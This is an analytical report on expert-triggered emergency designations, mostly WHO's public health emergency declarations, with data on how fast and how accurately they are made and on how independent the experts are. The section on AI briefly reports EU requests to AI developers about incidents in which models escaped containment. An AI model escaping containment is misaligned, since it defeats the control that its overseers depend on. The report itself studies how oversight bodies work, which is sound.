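# Expert-triggered emergency designations: their speed, accuracy and independence, and the case of dangerous AI capabilities

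## What an expert-triggered designation is

A designation is an official finding that an event, a firm or a product belongs to a class that needs special treatment. It is expert-triggered when a group of specialists judges the evidence or starts the procedure, even if someone else makes the final decision. Public authorities use such designations for epidemics, famines and large financial companies. Since June 2026, the European Union has also had a panel of scientists who can issue an alert about an AI model.

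On 17 May 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is a formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, the binding agreement among states on the cross-border spread of disease. According to WHO (2026), Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee of outside experts that advises on such declarations, and he did so "in view of the need for urgent action". The committee met on 19 May and agreed.

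### The parts of the mechanism

In May, steps that normally happen together happened separately and in an unusual order, so the parts of the mechanism are easy to tell apart.

A designation requires someone to watch for possible emergencies. Under the 2024 version of the regulations, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, each state assesses events on its own territory with a standard decision instrument. If an event may amount to an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. This notification can serve as the trigger, the act or condition that starts a designation. The state responsible for watching also has the most to lose, since other countries may respond to a notification with travel and trade restrictions. WHO advises against such restrictions but expects some governments to impose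 them anyway.

A designation also needs a criterion. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Tedros addressed each of these points in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, against 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from the Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to judge whether an outbreak meets it.

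The expert body in this instance is the Emergency Committee, which gives its views to the Director-General. The Director-General selects its members for each event, mostly from a standing roster, and they should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General is the deciding authority, meaning the person or institution whose decision gives a designation official effect. According to WHO's *Emergencies*, the Director-General considers the committee's views along with information from the states concerned and an assessment of the risks to health, travel and trade.

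Under Article 12 of the regulations, a declaration can come before the committee meets. If the Director-General and the affected states agree that an emergency exists, the Director-General asks the committee which measures to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the question of whether an emergency exists goes through the committee procedure first. In May, the Director-General therefore had to consult the two health ministers before making the declaration.

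A PHEIC has modest legal effects. On 22 May Tedros issued temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), they include exit screening at airports, ports and land crossings in the two affected countries, and no suspension of flights by other countries. Tedros also approved a further $3.4 million from WHO's contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. WHO may not make information that a state has reported in confidence generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, one of which is the declaration of a PHEIC.

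The Director-General ends a PHEIC by the same committee procedure once the event no longer meets the definition, and an affected state may propose that step. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, but the PHEIC itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General ends it. Tedros confirmed that the Ebola emergency was still in force on 18 November 2026, after the committee's third meeting. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that the Congo had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by then.

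### Four kinds of output

Expert bodies issue very different things under similar names. The most useful distinction is what each output obliges somebody to do.

| Output | What it changes | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Designation with legal effect | The legal duties of the designated party | Comply, or contest the finding |
| Mobilising declaration | Attention, funding and political priority | Little or nothing by law |
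| Warning that must be answered | The agenda of a named authority | Act, or account for not acting |
| Assessment | What decision-makers know | Nothing |

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of US regulators, can bring a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by designating it. WHO's declaration is mainly intended to put neighbouring countries on heightened alert and bring in international support, as Bernama's *WHO* (2026) reported on the day it was made. The European Systemic Risk Board, on which central bank governors hold most of the votes, issues warnings about the financial system and recommendations whose addressees must act or explain why they have not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments but issues no formal warnings or designations. The EU's scientific panel on AI can send the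 European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model. The Office must then either take measures or close the alert.

Some of these placements are rough. A PHEIC does create legal duties, but they fall mainly on WHO, whose Director-General must issue temporary recommendations and work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines. A warning can also be the first step towards a designation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert from the EU panel may lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk, and its provider then has to assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intrusion. The experts can start that process but cannot complete it. Under the AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may exercise"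 its investigative powers after an alert.

One body can issue several kinds of output, and it helps to fix the labels in advance. The published framework of Denmark's Systemic Risk Council distinguishes observations, warnings and recommendations. An observation means that risks may be building up and deserve close monitoring. The council always publishes it, and the recipients have no duty to act. Readers of an observation therefore know how worried to be and what the government has to do in response, which most readers of a headline about a "global health emergency" could not work out.

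The distinction also affects how to judge a body's record. An assessment places nothing in a class, so it cannot raise a false alarm in the sense that a designation can. A mobilising declaration imposes few direct duties, so an official can make it early on limited evidence, as Tedros did. A company has reason to contest a finding that puts it under new obligations, so the people drafting the finding will spend time making sure it can withstand a challenge. A direct comparison of the speed of FSOC and WHO would mostly reflect this difference in the obligations their decisions impose.

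### Why finding an emergency and using the powers are often separate

Someone who gains powers in an emergency has a reason to declare one. US law is the standard example of letting the same person declare the emergency and use the powers. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, describes a vast number of statutes that let a president redirect funding, suspend laws or freeze foreign assets after declaring a national emergency, which the president can do alone.

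Ending an emergency is harder. Weitzman (2021) traces the difficulty to the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after which Congress amended the National Emergencies Act. Since then, Congress has in practice needed a two-thirds majority in both Houses, enough to override a veto, to end an emergency against the president's will. Donald Trump's 2019 declaration at the Mexican border, which Weitzman calls a pretext to secure funding for a wall, exposed the imbalance between president and Congress. Joe Biden had the same incentive despite his opposite politics. In 2022 he "tried a similar move", as Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, turning to emergency powers to forgive student debt after Congress had failed to legislate.

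The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed separating the power to confirm an emergency from the power to act on it. In the passage that the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, reproduces, the government may give orders that nobody could give in normal times, but only for as long as a legislative assembly confirms that an emergency exists. The assembly can revoke or restrict those powers at any moment. Afterwards it can undo particular measures and compensate the people who had to submit to them. The Mises Institute objects that the elites in the two bodies may share nearly the same interests and ideology, in which case separating the powers achieves little.

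The objection is a good one, and expert bodies partly answer it. An epidemiologist at a university gains no new powers when WHO declares an emergency. But this answer depends on how independent the experts are of the authority they advise, and a committee is not very independent if that authority picked its members one by one.

European financial law takes the division further. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), when the Systemic Risk Board determines that an emergency may arise, it sends a confidential warning and an assessment to the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. If the Council decides that an emergency exists, the European supervisory authorities for banks, insurers and securities markets receive special powers. No single institution both raises the alarm and acts on it, but this adds a handover during a crisis that may be changing within hours.

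Constitutional writers worry mainly about governments that are too quick to find an emergency. With expert-triggered designations, the temptation to ignore or deny one is at least as important. A state that confirms an outbreak may lose trade and visitors, and a regulator that accepts a warning has to act on it, perhaps against a powerful company. Separation helps guard against this temptation, and the health regulations contain two small provisions for the same purpose. An affected state that disagrees with the Director-General can hold up the procedure for only 48 hours, and it may not seek to postpone the committee's meeting to prepare its case.

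Ending a designation raises the same problem, because whoever benefits from an emergency has a motive to prolong it. Bari's standard constitutional model for emergency powers therefore includes rules for continuing and ending an emergency as well as for proclaiming one.

### What experts add and what they cost

The most important knowledge experts bring is the ability to read a small amount of evidence correctly. In May, WHO had only eight confirmed Ebola cases, but they came from just 13 samples that teams had collected in various areas. WHO reasoned that such a high share of positives, together with clusters of unexplained deaths, pointed to an outbreak much larger than the one on record. A layman with the same figures might well have waited for more evidence.

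They also bring credibility if the appointment rules are strict enough. No member of the Systemic Risk Board's General Board may have a role in the financial industry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a comparable rule for the EU's AI panel. Members may have no job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest.

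A designation also gives political cover to a minister or agency head who must take an unpopular step, because they can point to the committee that advised it. WHO's advice on 17 May was to consider postponing mass gatherings, and by 20 May Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people. It is unclear whether the advice swayed the government, but it cannot have made the decision harder to defend. Officials can also use expert advice to justify doing nothing, which makes it difficult to tell who was responsible for a delay.

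The most obvious drawback is delay. In May, Tedros considered two days too long to wait. In the EU, at least 31 of the AI panel's 60 members must vote for an alert before it can go out. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, but if the Office asks for more information, the two weeks begin only once the alert is complete.

Caution is harder to measure. Scientists learn not to assert what they cannot show, a sound habit in journal articles that may delay an alarm until the damage is done. Voting rules can strengthen this habit. For example, the Systemic Risk Board can adopt a warning by simple majority but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to make it public.

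The remaining problem is argument over who chose the experts. Villarreal (2022) describes WHO's Emergency Committee as "handpicked" and says that Directors-General had up to that point followed its views "without exception", although it lacked the final say. Critics could therefore complain either that unelected specialists were in effect deciding, or that the Director-General was taking advice from a group he or she had chosen. The second complaint could also be made about the EU panel, since the Commission appoints its members and the AI Office, which receives the alerts, helps to run its secretariat.

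### The question for AI

These trade-offs now matter to people building new institutions. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter urging EU leaders to back it. The EU panel has almost no record yet. In its first months, it contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, 25 November 2026). The Commission's notice mentions no qualified alert.

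Anyone designing or judging such a panel therefore has to reason from older bodies in other fields. They need to know how quickly those bodies acted, how often they were right, and how independent they were of those who appointed them, held the evidence or stood to lose from an alarm. They also need to ask how much of that record applies to AI, where the company that built the model often holds the evidence of danger, and where no laboratory can yet test a sample and report a positive or negative result.

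## How to measure speed, accuracy and independence

### Recognition delay and decision delay

Any fair measure of speed must divide the time before a designation into two parts, because a committee cannot declare an emergency that nobody has noticed. Recognition delay is the time from the start of the danger until the people able to report it have confirmed it. Decision delay is the time from that confirmation to the designation. An expert body and its deciding authority are responsible only for decision delay, because recognition depends on clinics and laboratories that they rarely control.

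Recognition often takes weeks. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) timed 347 outbreaks. The median delay from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery, 32 to the first public report, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a published WHO report. Detection took longer in fragile states, with a median of 29 days from onset in the systematic review *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*. The median delay from detection was 23 days to confirmation and 30 days to an official declaration, so the decision to declare seems to have added about a week to the more than seven weeks that detection and confirmation took. That week is a rough estimate at best, because the medians come from different and very small groups of outbreaks.

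In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2023), Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues worked with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to date each stage of 41 events and find where time was lost. Under fixed definitions, a new disease emerges on the day the first linked patient has symptoms, detection is the day any source first records the event, and notification is the day a responsible health authority first hears of it. The median event took six days to detect, and the slowest took 157. Officials named 41 obstacles to detection, of which 25 were in health facilities or communities and only three were at national level. The most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease, which a faster committee at the top would not have changed.

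Countries can collect such dates routinely. Thailand extended the method to the whole country in 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there between January 2024 and June 2025. Local teams detected 85% of them within the seven-day target.

Without the split, a body can also get credit for other people's work. Kluberg and colleagues found that discovery became much faster after June 2007, when the current health regulations took effect. But when they repeated the comparison with other dividing years, the improvement was largest for 2005, two years before the new rules.

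Someone other than the expert body may also cause some of the decision delay, since a government can confirm an outbreak and then hesitate to report it. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 of the national offices that report to WHO, and 40% said they needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying. An evaluator should therefore record when the expert body received the evidence and attribute any earlier delay to whoever held it. It also matters who sets the standard of confirmation, because a committee that insists on more laboratory results can make its decision delay look short by lengthening the recognition delay.

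### What a trigger catches and what it flags by mistake

Three numbers describe accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that a trigger flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous. A trigger that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless, so no single figure is enough.

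*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) measured all three for the test that states use to decide whether to notify WHO of an event. The test has four questions: is the effect on public health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

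The researchers started from a published list of 335 emerging-disease events and worked backwards from the most recent. Removing duplicates, ineligible events and those with too little information left 175. One investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information from the time it occurred. Three experts then judged with hindsight whether the event had been serious, had been unusual, had spread internationally and had led to restrictions. They scored each of these four statements on a five-point scale, without knowing one another's scores or whether the investigator had flagged the event. The researchers counted an event as truly dangerous if the combined scores supported at least two of the statements.

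| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

Sensitivity was 95.6%, specificity 38% and positive predictive value about 36%. Edelstein and colleagues think false positives are preferable to missed events, at least while states send few notifications, because a missed event could do great harm. They attribute the false positives mainly to vague wording. The investigator's answers agreed with the experts' verdict in only 49.7% of cases on seriousness and 58.3% on unusualness, compared with 96% on travel and trade restrictions.

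Officials would probably get somewhat different results. The investigator applied the questions rigidly to every event, whereas an official would discard the least worrying events before opening the form. An official may also have political or economic reasons not to notify WHO, which a desk exercise cannot reproduce. The study covers only the notification step, so it does not measure how well WHO chooses among the events it hears about.

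The positive predictive value also depends on how common dangerous events are among those reviewed. In this sample 26% of the events were dangerous, a high share but unsurprising for events already in the scientific literature. Suppose instead that an office screens 1,000 events, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 19 of the 20 dangerous events and 608 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 19 of its 627 flags, or about 3%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 38% to 98%.

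At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the probability of danger only to 3%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%. Such a trigger is therefore mainly useful for identifying events that an office can safely set aside.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be worth acting on. The standard rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that action would avert, exceeds the cost of acting:

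*p × L > C*

*L* covers only avoidable losses. If a volcano will bury a road whether or not anyone gives a warning, the road does not count.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a false alarm at Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, at $0.5 million. It assumes that one missed eruption in five leads to a catastrophic loss of $20 million, so the average loss from a missed eruption is $4 million. If closing the site costs $0.5 million whether or not the volcano erupts, closure is worthwhile when the probability of an eruption exceeds 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. At a probability of 20%, for example, closure averts an expected loss of $0.8 million, which is more than it costs. On a day when an eruption would certainly catch a group of visitors, the expected loss from a missed eruption rises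 to the full $20 million and the threshold falls to 2.5%.

Under this rule, the same evidence can justify a mild response but not a severe one. A flag that is right 3% of the time justifies any step that costs less than 3% of the loss it would avert. A report to WHO will usually meet that condition, but closing a border may not. The same reasoning favours screening AI models in two stages, with a cheap test before a demanding one.

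A forecasting system can be worth using even if it raises many false alarms. An eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan killed 63 people in 2014. Ardid and colleagues ran a forecasting model on the records from 2013 and 2014 and estimated that it would have reduced the avoidable losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for one eruption. The estimate assumes that the authorities would have closed the trails every time the model raised an alarm.

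The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are partly political. Ardid and colleagues note that official benchmarks for the value of a life range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States, and a higher value lowers the threshold for action. Closures and missed warnings also harm different people. At Whakaari, tour operators lose revenue with every closure, while visitors and workers risk death if no warning comes. Scientists can estimate *p*, but someone with public authority should set *L* and *C*, preferably before a case arises and those who would lose money from an alarm start lobbying.

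With a fixed body of evidence, lowering the threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms. More evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to collect, and the avoidable loss shrinks as harm occurs in the meantime. In the Whakaari example, with a 20% probability of eruption, acting at once averts an expected $0.8 million and costs $0.5 million, for an expected gain of $0.3 million. If a further test would show for certain whether the volcano would erupt, but half of the avoidable loss would become unavoidable before the result came in, waiting would bring a 20% chance of spending $0.5 million to avert $2 million, which is also worth $0.3 million. Here it is better to act on the weaker evidence if the delay would make more than half of the avoidable loss unavoidable.

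American tornado forecasters have faced this trade-off. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that they put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms from 2012 onwards. The share of warnings that were false fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about and the time people had to take shelter.

The value of an earlier alarm also varies from case to case. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that more urgent testing of samples from California could have brought the global alert for the 2009 influenza pandemic forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States, so an alert that early would probably not have contained it.

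### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The cost-loss rule as stated counts only the immediate harm from a false alarm. The total harm is greater if people then ignore the next warning. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals one minus the positive predictive value.

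The most worrying result comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), who compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Where an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. But casualty figures cannot show whether people ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents within a month of a warning what they had done, and found that the false-alarm ratio in their county helped predict whether they had protected themselves.

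Lim and colleagues found no such relationship in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states, but their sample was not ideal for detecting one. The average false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so few people had reliable warnings for comparison.

Both teams found that people have little idea of the actual false alarm ratio where they live. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same from a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, whatever the true ratio. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture during a storm in 2023, found no significant effect of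 that belief.

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) therefore uses an online experiment, conducted in the United Kingdom. Participants were randomly assigned to different forecasting systems and could pay for protection against extreme seasons. The group that had false alarms in 48% of the early rounds paid less for protection when warned than the group with accurate forecasts, which had them in 13%. This effect was small compared with that of the forecast's stated probability, which participants continued to respond to. Participants who had experienced many missed alarms paid more, with or without a warning.

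False alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but less than officials tend to fear. An expert body can limit this effect by publishing a probability with each alarm, so that people don't mistake a 20% risk for a prediction that the emergency will happen.

This research is about households and the weather, but most designations go to ministries, regulators and companies. Professionals who work with automatic alarms may be a better comparison. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews evidence that frequent false alarms lower operators' trust, slow their reactions and make them less inclined to respond. An official with a queue of alerts to process is in much the same position.

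False alarms may also make those who issue them more cautious. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, links WHO's hesitation in 2014 to its overreaction to influenza in 2009. Such a link is hard to prove from one case, but an institution that has just been investigated over a false alarm has an obvious reason to wait next time.

### Five questions about independence

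Evaluators cannot calculate independence as they can sensitivity, but they can break the question of whether a body is independent into narrower ones that they should be able to answer from its rules, budget and published records.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | Whether the authority they advise selects them, and whether it does so case by case or for a fixed term |
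| Who holds the evidence? | Whether the body can get data without the consent of the party under review |
| Who can overrule them? | Whether anyone can block, delay or edit a finding, and has to give reasons |
| Who pays? | Who funds the body, and who loses money when it raises an alarm |
| Is dissent published? | Whether votes, minority views and reasons become public, and how soon |

Even a panel of outsiders with no conflicts of interest is not independent if it sees only the evidence an interested party chooses to send. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 25% of national offices worried that early contact with WHO might needlessly alarm their own government, and 18% worried about unnecessary travel or trade restrictions. WHO commissioned the survey, so some officials may have understated these concerns.

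One practical check is to count how often someone other than the responsible party first reported a danger. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* sorts 398 outbreaks by whether a governmental or a nongovernmental source first made them public.

People with money at stake can exert pressure even when they don't pay the experts. Ardid and colleagues mention lobbying by tourism operators at Whakaari and at Copahue, a volcano on the border between Chile and Argentina. The operators don't need to influence the scientists if they can persuade the officials who decide whether to close the site.

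Whether officials actually overrule their experts is better evidence of independence than whether they have the formal power to do so, but even that record can be ambiguous. The unbroken agreement that Villarreal described between WHO's Directors-General and their committees may only mean that the members had a good idea of what the Director-General wanted. Published dissent would help to show whether this was so, because a committee that disagrees openly and sometimes gives unwelcome advice is unlikely to be a rubber stamp.

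The five answers show where someone could apply pressure to a body, but a body can score well on all of them and still be timid. The checklist is therefore most useful alongside its record of decisions, particularly those that went against the people who appointed the experts or supplied the evidence.

### Few cases, disputed alarms and averted disasters

Emergencies are rare, so most expert bodies have too short a record for precise percentages. Before the study by Edelstein and colleagues, researchers had put the sensitivity of the WHO notification test at 80% based on five events. One different answer would have moved that figure by 20 percentage points. Even a perfect record proves little when it is short. A body that misses a quarter of dangerous events has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

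Practice on common events may not carry over to rare ones. In Uganda, health teams took considerably less time to diagnose an outbreak after detecting it when the disease had often triggered an emergency response, according to *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*. Good average times may therefore hide poor performance on the unfamiliar cases for which an expert body is most needed.

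People also disagree about what counts as a correct alarm. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no funnel touches down in the warned area within the stated period. Trainor and colleagues found that the public uses many other definitions. Some people regard a tornado that changes direction as a near miss, and others think a false alarm means a siren went off by accident. In Kyushu, residents tended to accept a flood warning as correct if the river merely reached a dangerous level. Experts also disagree with one another. In the study by Edelstein and colleagues, the three panel members' individual verdicts matched the panel's consensus in 77% to 86% of cases.

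A false alarm here means a designation of something that did not meet the criterion on the evidence available at the time, so an alarm can be correct even if nothing happens. During unrest at La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976 and 1977, the authorities evacuated residents, but the expected eruption never came. Ardid and colleagues report that later assessments judged the evacuation justified. In the period they studied, Mount Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with busy ski fields, had two minor eruptions and no casualties, which they attribute to favourable timing and limited exposure. An authority that had issued no warnings there would have had a spotless record, but that record would not have been evidence of good judgement.

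It is clear afterwards whether an alarm about a volcano was correct, because an evacuation does not affect whether the volcano erupts. An alarm about an epidemic is harder to judge because the response changes the outcome. If an early alarm leads to quick isolation and the outbreak dies out, the alarm looks unnecessary because it worked. The Edelstein study may have this problem. Its experts asked whether each event had been serious and had spread internationally, so an outbreak that doctors contained early could count as harmless and its flag as an error. If some of the 80 false positives are of this kind, the test's true specificity is higher than 38%.

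A better method is to give assessors the file as it stood on the day of the decision, conceal the outcome, and ask whether the event met the criterion. This is difficult with famous cases. Edelstein and colleagues acknowledge that their investigator could recognise events such as the emergence of Nipah virus from the description alone. Expert bodies could make later evaluation easier by recording with each decision how likely they think serious harm is with and without a response. Evaluators could then compare those probabilities with what happened across many decisions, including decisions not to designate an emergency.

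## How the WHO declares an emergency, and how fast it has done so

WHO has declared nine PHEICs since the current International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, too few for reliable averages. But the dates are public, and they show both how long a committee deliberated and how long it took before anyone asked for its advice.

### The steps from a first report to a declaration

A state has 24 hours to notify WHO of an event, counted from its own assessment rather than from the first illness or death. A government that has not recognised an outbreak, or has put off assessing it, is therefore not late. States assess most events with the four-question test whose accuracy Edelstein and colleagues measured. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, without applying the test.

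Under the amended regulations, WHO can gather information through its own surveillance without waiting for a state to report an event, and it asks the state to verify reports from other sources (*Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, Dutch government treaty series, Officiële Bekendmakingen). The state must reply within 24 hours and pass on whatever public health information it has. After a notification, the state must keep sending laboratory results, case numbers and details of its control measures. The regulations set no penalty for missing these deadlines.

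The Director-General then decides whether the event meets the three-part definition of a PHEIC. The definition is lenient, since it requires only a risk of international spread, not a case abroad, and only a possible need for a coordinated response. Its criteria don't include whether a declaration would help.

Article 12 makes the Emergency Committee's advice one of five things the Director-General must consider, and no provision requires the Director-General to follow it. The 2005 text already allowed what Tedros did in May 2026, when he declared an emergency before the committee met.

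After declaring an emergency, WHO issues temporary recommendations. A state may go further than WHO advises, but if its measures restrict international traffic, it must send WHO a public health justification within 48 hours (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). Because the recommendations lapse after three months, the committee has to meet regularly. The Ebola committee met on 19 May, 18 August and 17 November 2026, at intervals of 13 weeks. The emergency WHO declared over polio in 2014 is still in force after many such reviews.

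### What the 2024 amendments changed

On 11 March 2020, six weeks after declaring COVID-19 a PHEIC, Tedros called it a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning in the regulations, and there was no procedure for using it. Jee, who sat on the COVID-19 committee, pointed out that WHO had never defined exact criteria for it.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, filled this gap on 1 June 2024 with a higher level called a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions:

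- it has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The phrase "at high risk" lets a Director-General declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. Most provisions treat the new level as one kind of PHEIC, so it has few legal effects of its own and serves mainly as a stronger signal. Tedros has not yet declared a pandemic emergency, and he found in May and August 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

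Negotiators added a level above the PHEIC but none below it. A Director-General who is worried about an outbreak, but not yet sure that it is extraordinary, must still either declare a global emergency or raise no formal alarm. The remaining amendments deal mostly with matters outside the declaration itself. They require each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, add provisions on financing and on access to vaccines and medicines, and set up a committee of states to oversee implementation.

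The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, a year after WHO notified states of them. States that had rejected an earlier amendment shortening the timetable had longer to object, until 19 March 2026 (WHO, 2024). The United States and Italy are among the states that rejected the 2024 amendments, both in July 2025. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the older text, so a PHEIC applies to it as before.

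### Nine declarations by one rule

For every event in the table, decision delay is the time from the day a state first officially reported the event to WHO or publicly confirmed it, whichever came first, to the day of the declaration. The last column shows how much of that delay passed before the committee first met.

| Emergency | First official report or confirmation | First committee meeting | Declaration | End | Decision delay (days) | Before first meeting (days) |
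|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 10 Aug 2010 | 7 | 7 |
| Polio | No clear start | 28 Apr 2014 | 5 May 2014 | In force | – | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 Mar 2014 | 6 Aug 2014 | 8 Aug 2014 | 29 Mar 2016 | 138 | 136 |
| Zika and microcephaly | Late Oct 2015 | 1 Feb 2016 | 1 Feb 2016 | 18 Nov 2016 | About 95 | About 95 |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 Aug 2018 | 17 Oct 2018 | 17 Jul 2019 | 26 Jun 2020 | 350 | 77 |
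| COVID-19 | 31 Dec 2019 | 22 Jan 2020 | 30 Jan 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 30 | 22 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 Jun 2022 | 23 Jul 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 77 | 47 |
| Mpox | Late Jul 2024 | 14 Aug 2024 | 14 Aug 2024 | 5 Sep 2025 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 15 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | In force | 2 | Committee met afterwards |

Polio has no starting date because it was an old disease whose renewed spread threatened a long-running eradication campaign. For the other eight emergencies, the delay ranges from two to 350 days, with a median of about 54.

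In six of the eight emergencies, most or all of the delay came before the committee's first meeting. The exceptions are the Kivu epidemic, where the committee repeatedly advised against a declaration, and the 2026 epidemic, where Tedros did not wait for its advice. Earlier meetings, which the Director-General can call, would usually have saved more time than quicker deliberation.

The starting dates involve some judgement. For Zika, the count starts when Brazil reported an unusual number of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, because those clusters were the reason for the declaration. The virus had reached Brazil months earlier. The choice of date matters even more for mpox in 2024.

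### West Africa, 2014

The first known victim of the West African Ebola epidemic died in Guinea on 28 December 2013. WHO was notified 85 days later, on 23 March 2014, according to *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026). By then there were 49 cases and 29 deaths, and the virus had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone.

Another 138 days passed before the declaration on 8 August. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran many of the treatment centres, warned that the epidemic was out of control. In July, an infected traveller carried the virus by air to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. The committee needed only two days, but it did not meet until 6 August, by which time the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases, about 35 times as many as in March.

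Of the 223 days between the first known death and the declaration, 62% fell after WHO had been officially informed, and better laboratories could not have shortened that part of the delay. Poor surveillance explains why the outbreak was already large in March, but not why WHO waited until August to declare an emergency.

The epidemic eventually reached 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths. It is uncertain how many of them an earlier declaration would have prevented. Ugwu and colleagues cite a model of Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, which had 164 cases. In the model, a five-month delay in the response produced an epidemic nearly as large as the West African one. But a response can begin without a PHEIC, and WHO and MSF both had teams in Guinea within days of the notification. The model therefore gives an idea of the harm from a late response, which is not the same as the harm from a late declaration.

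### COVID-19, 2020

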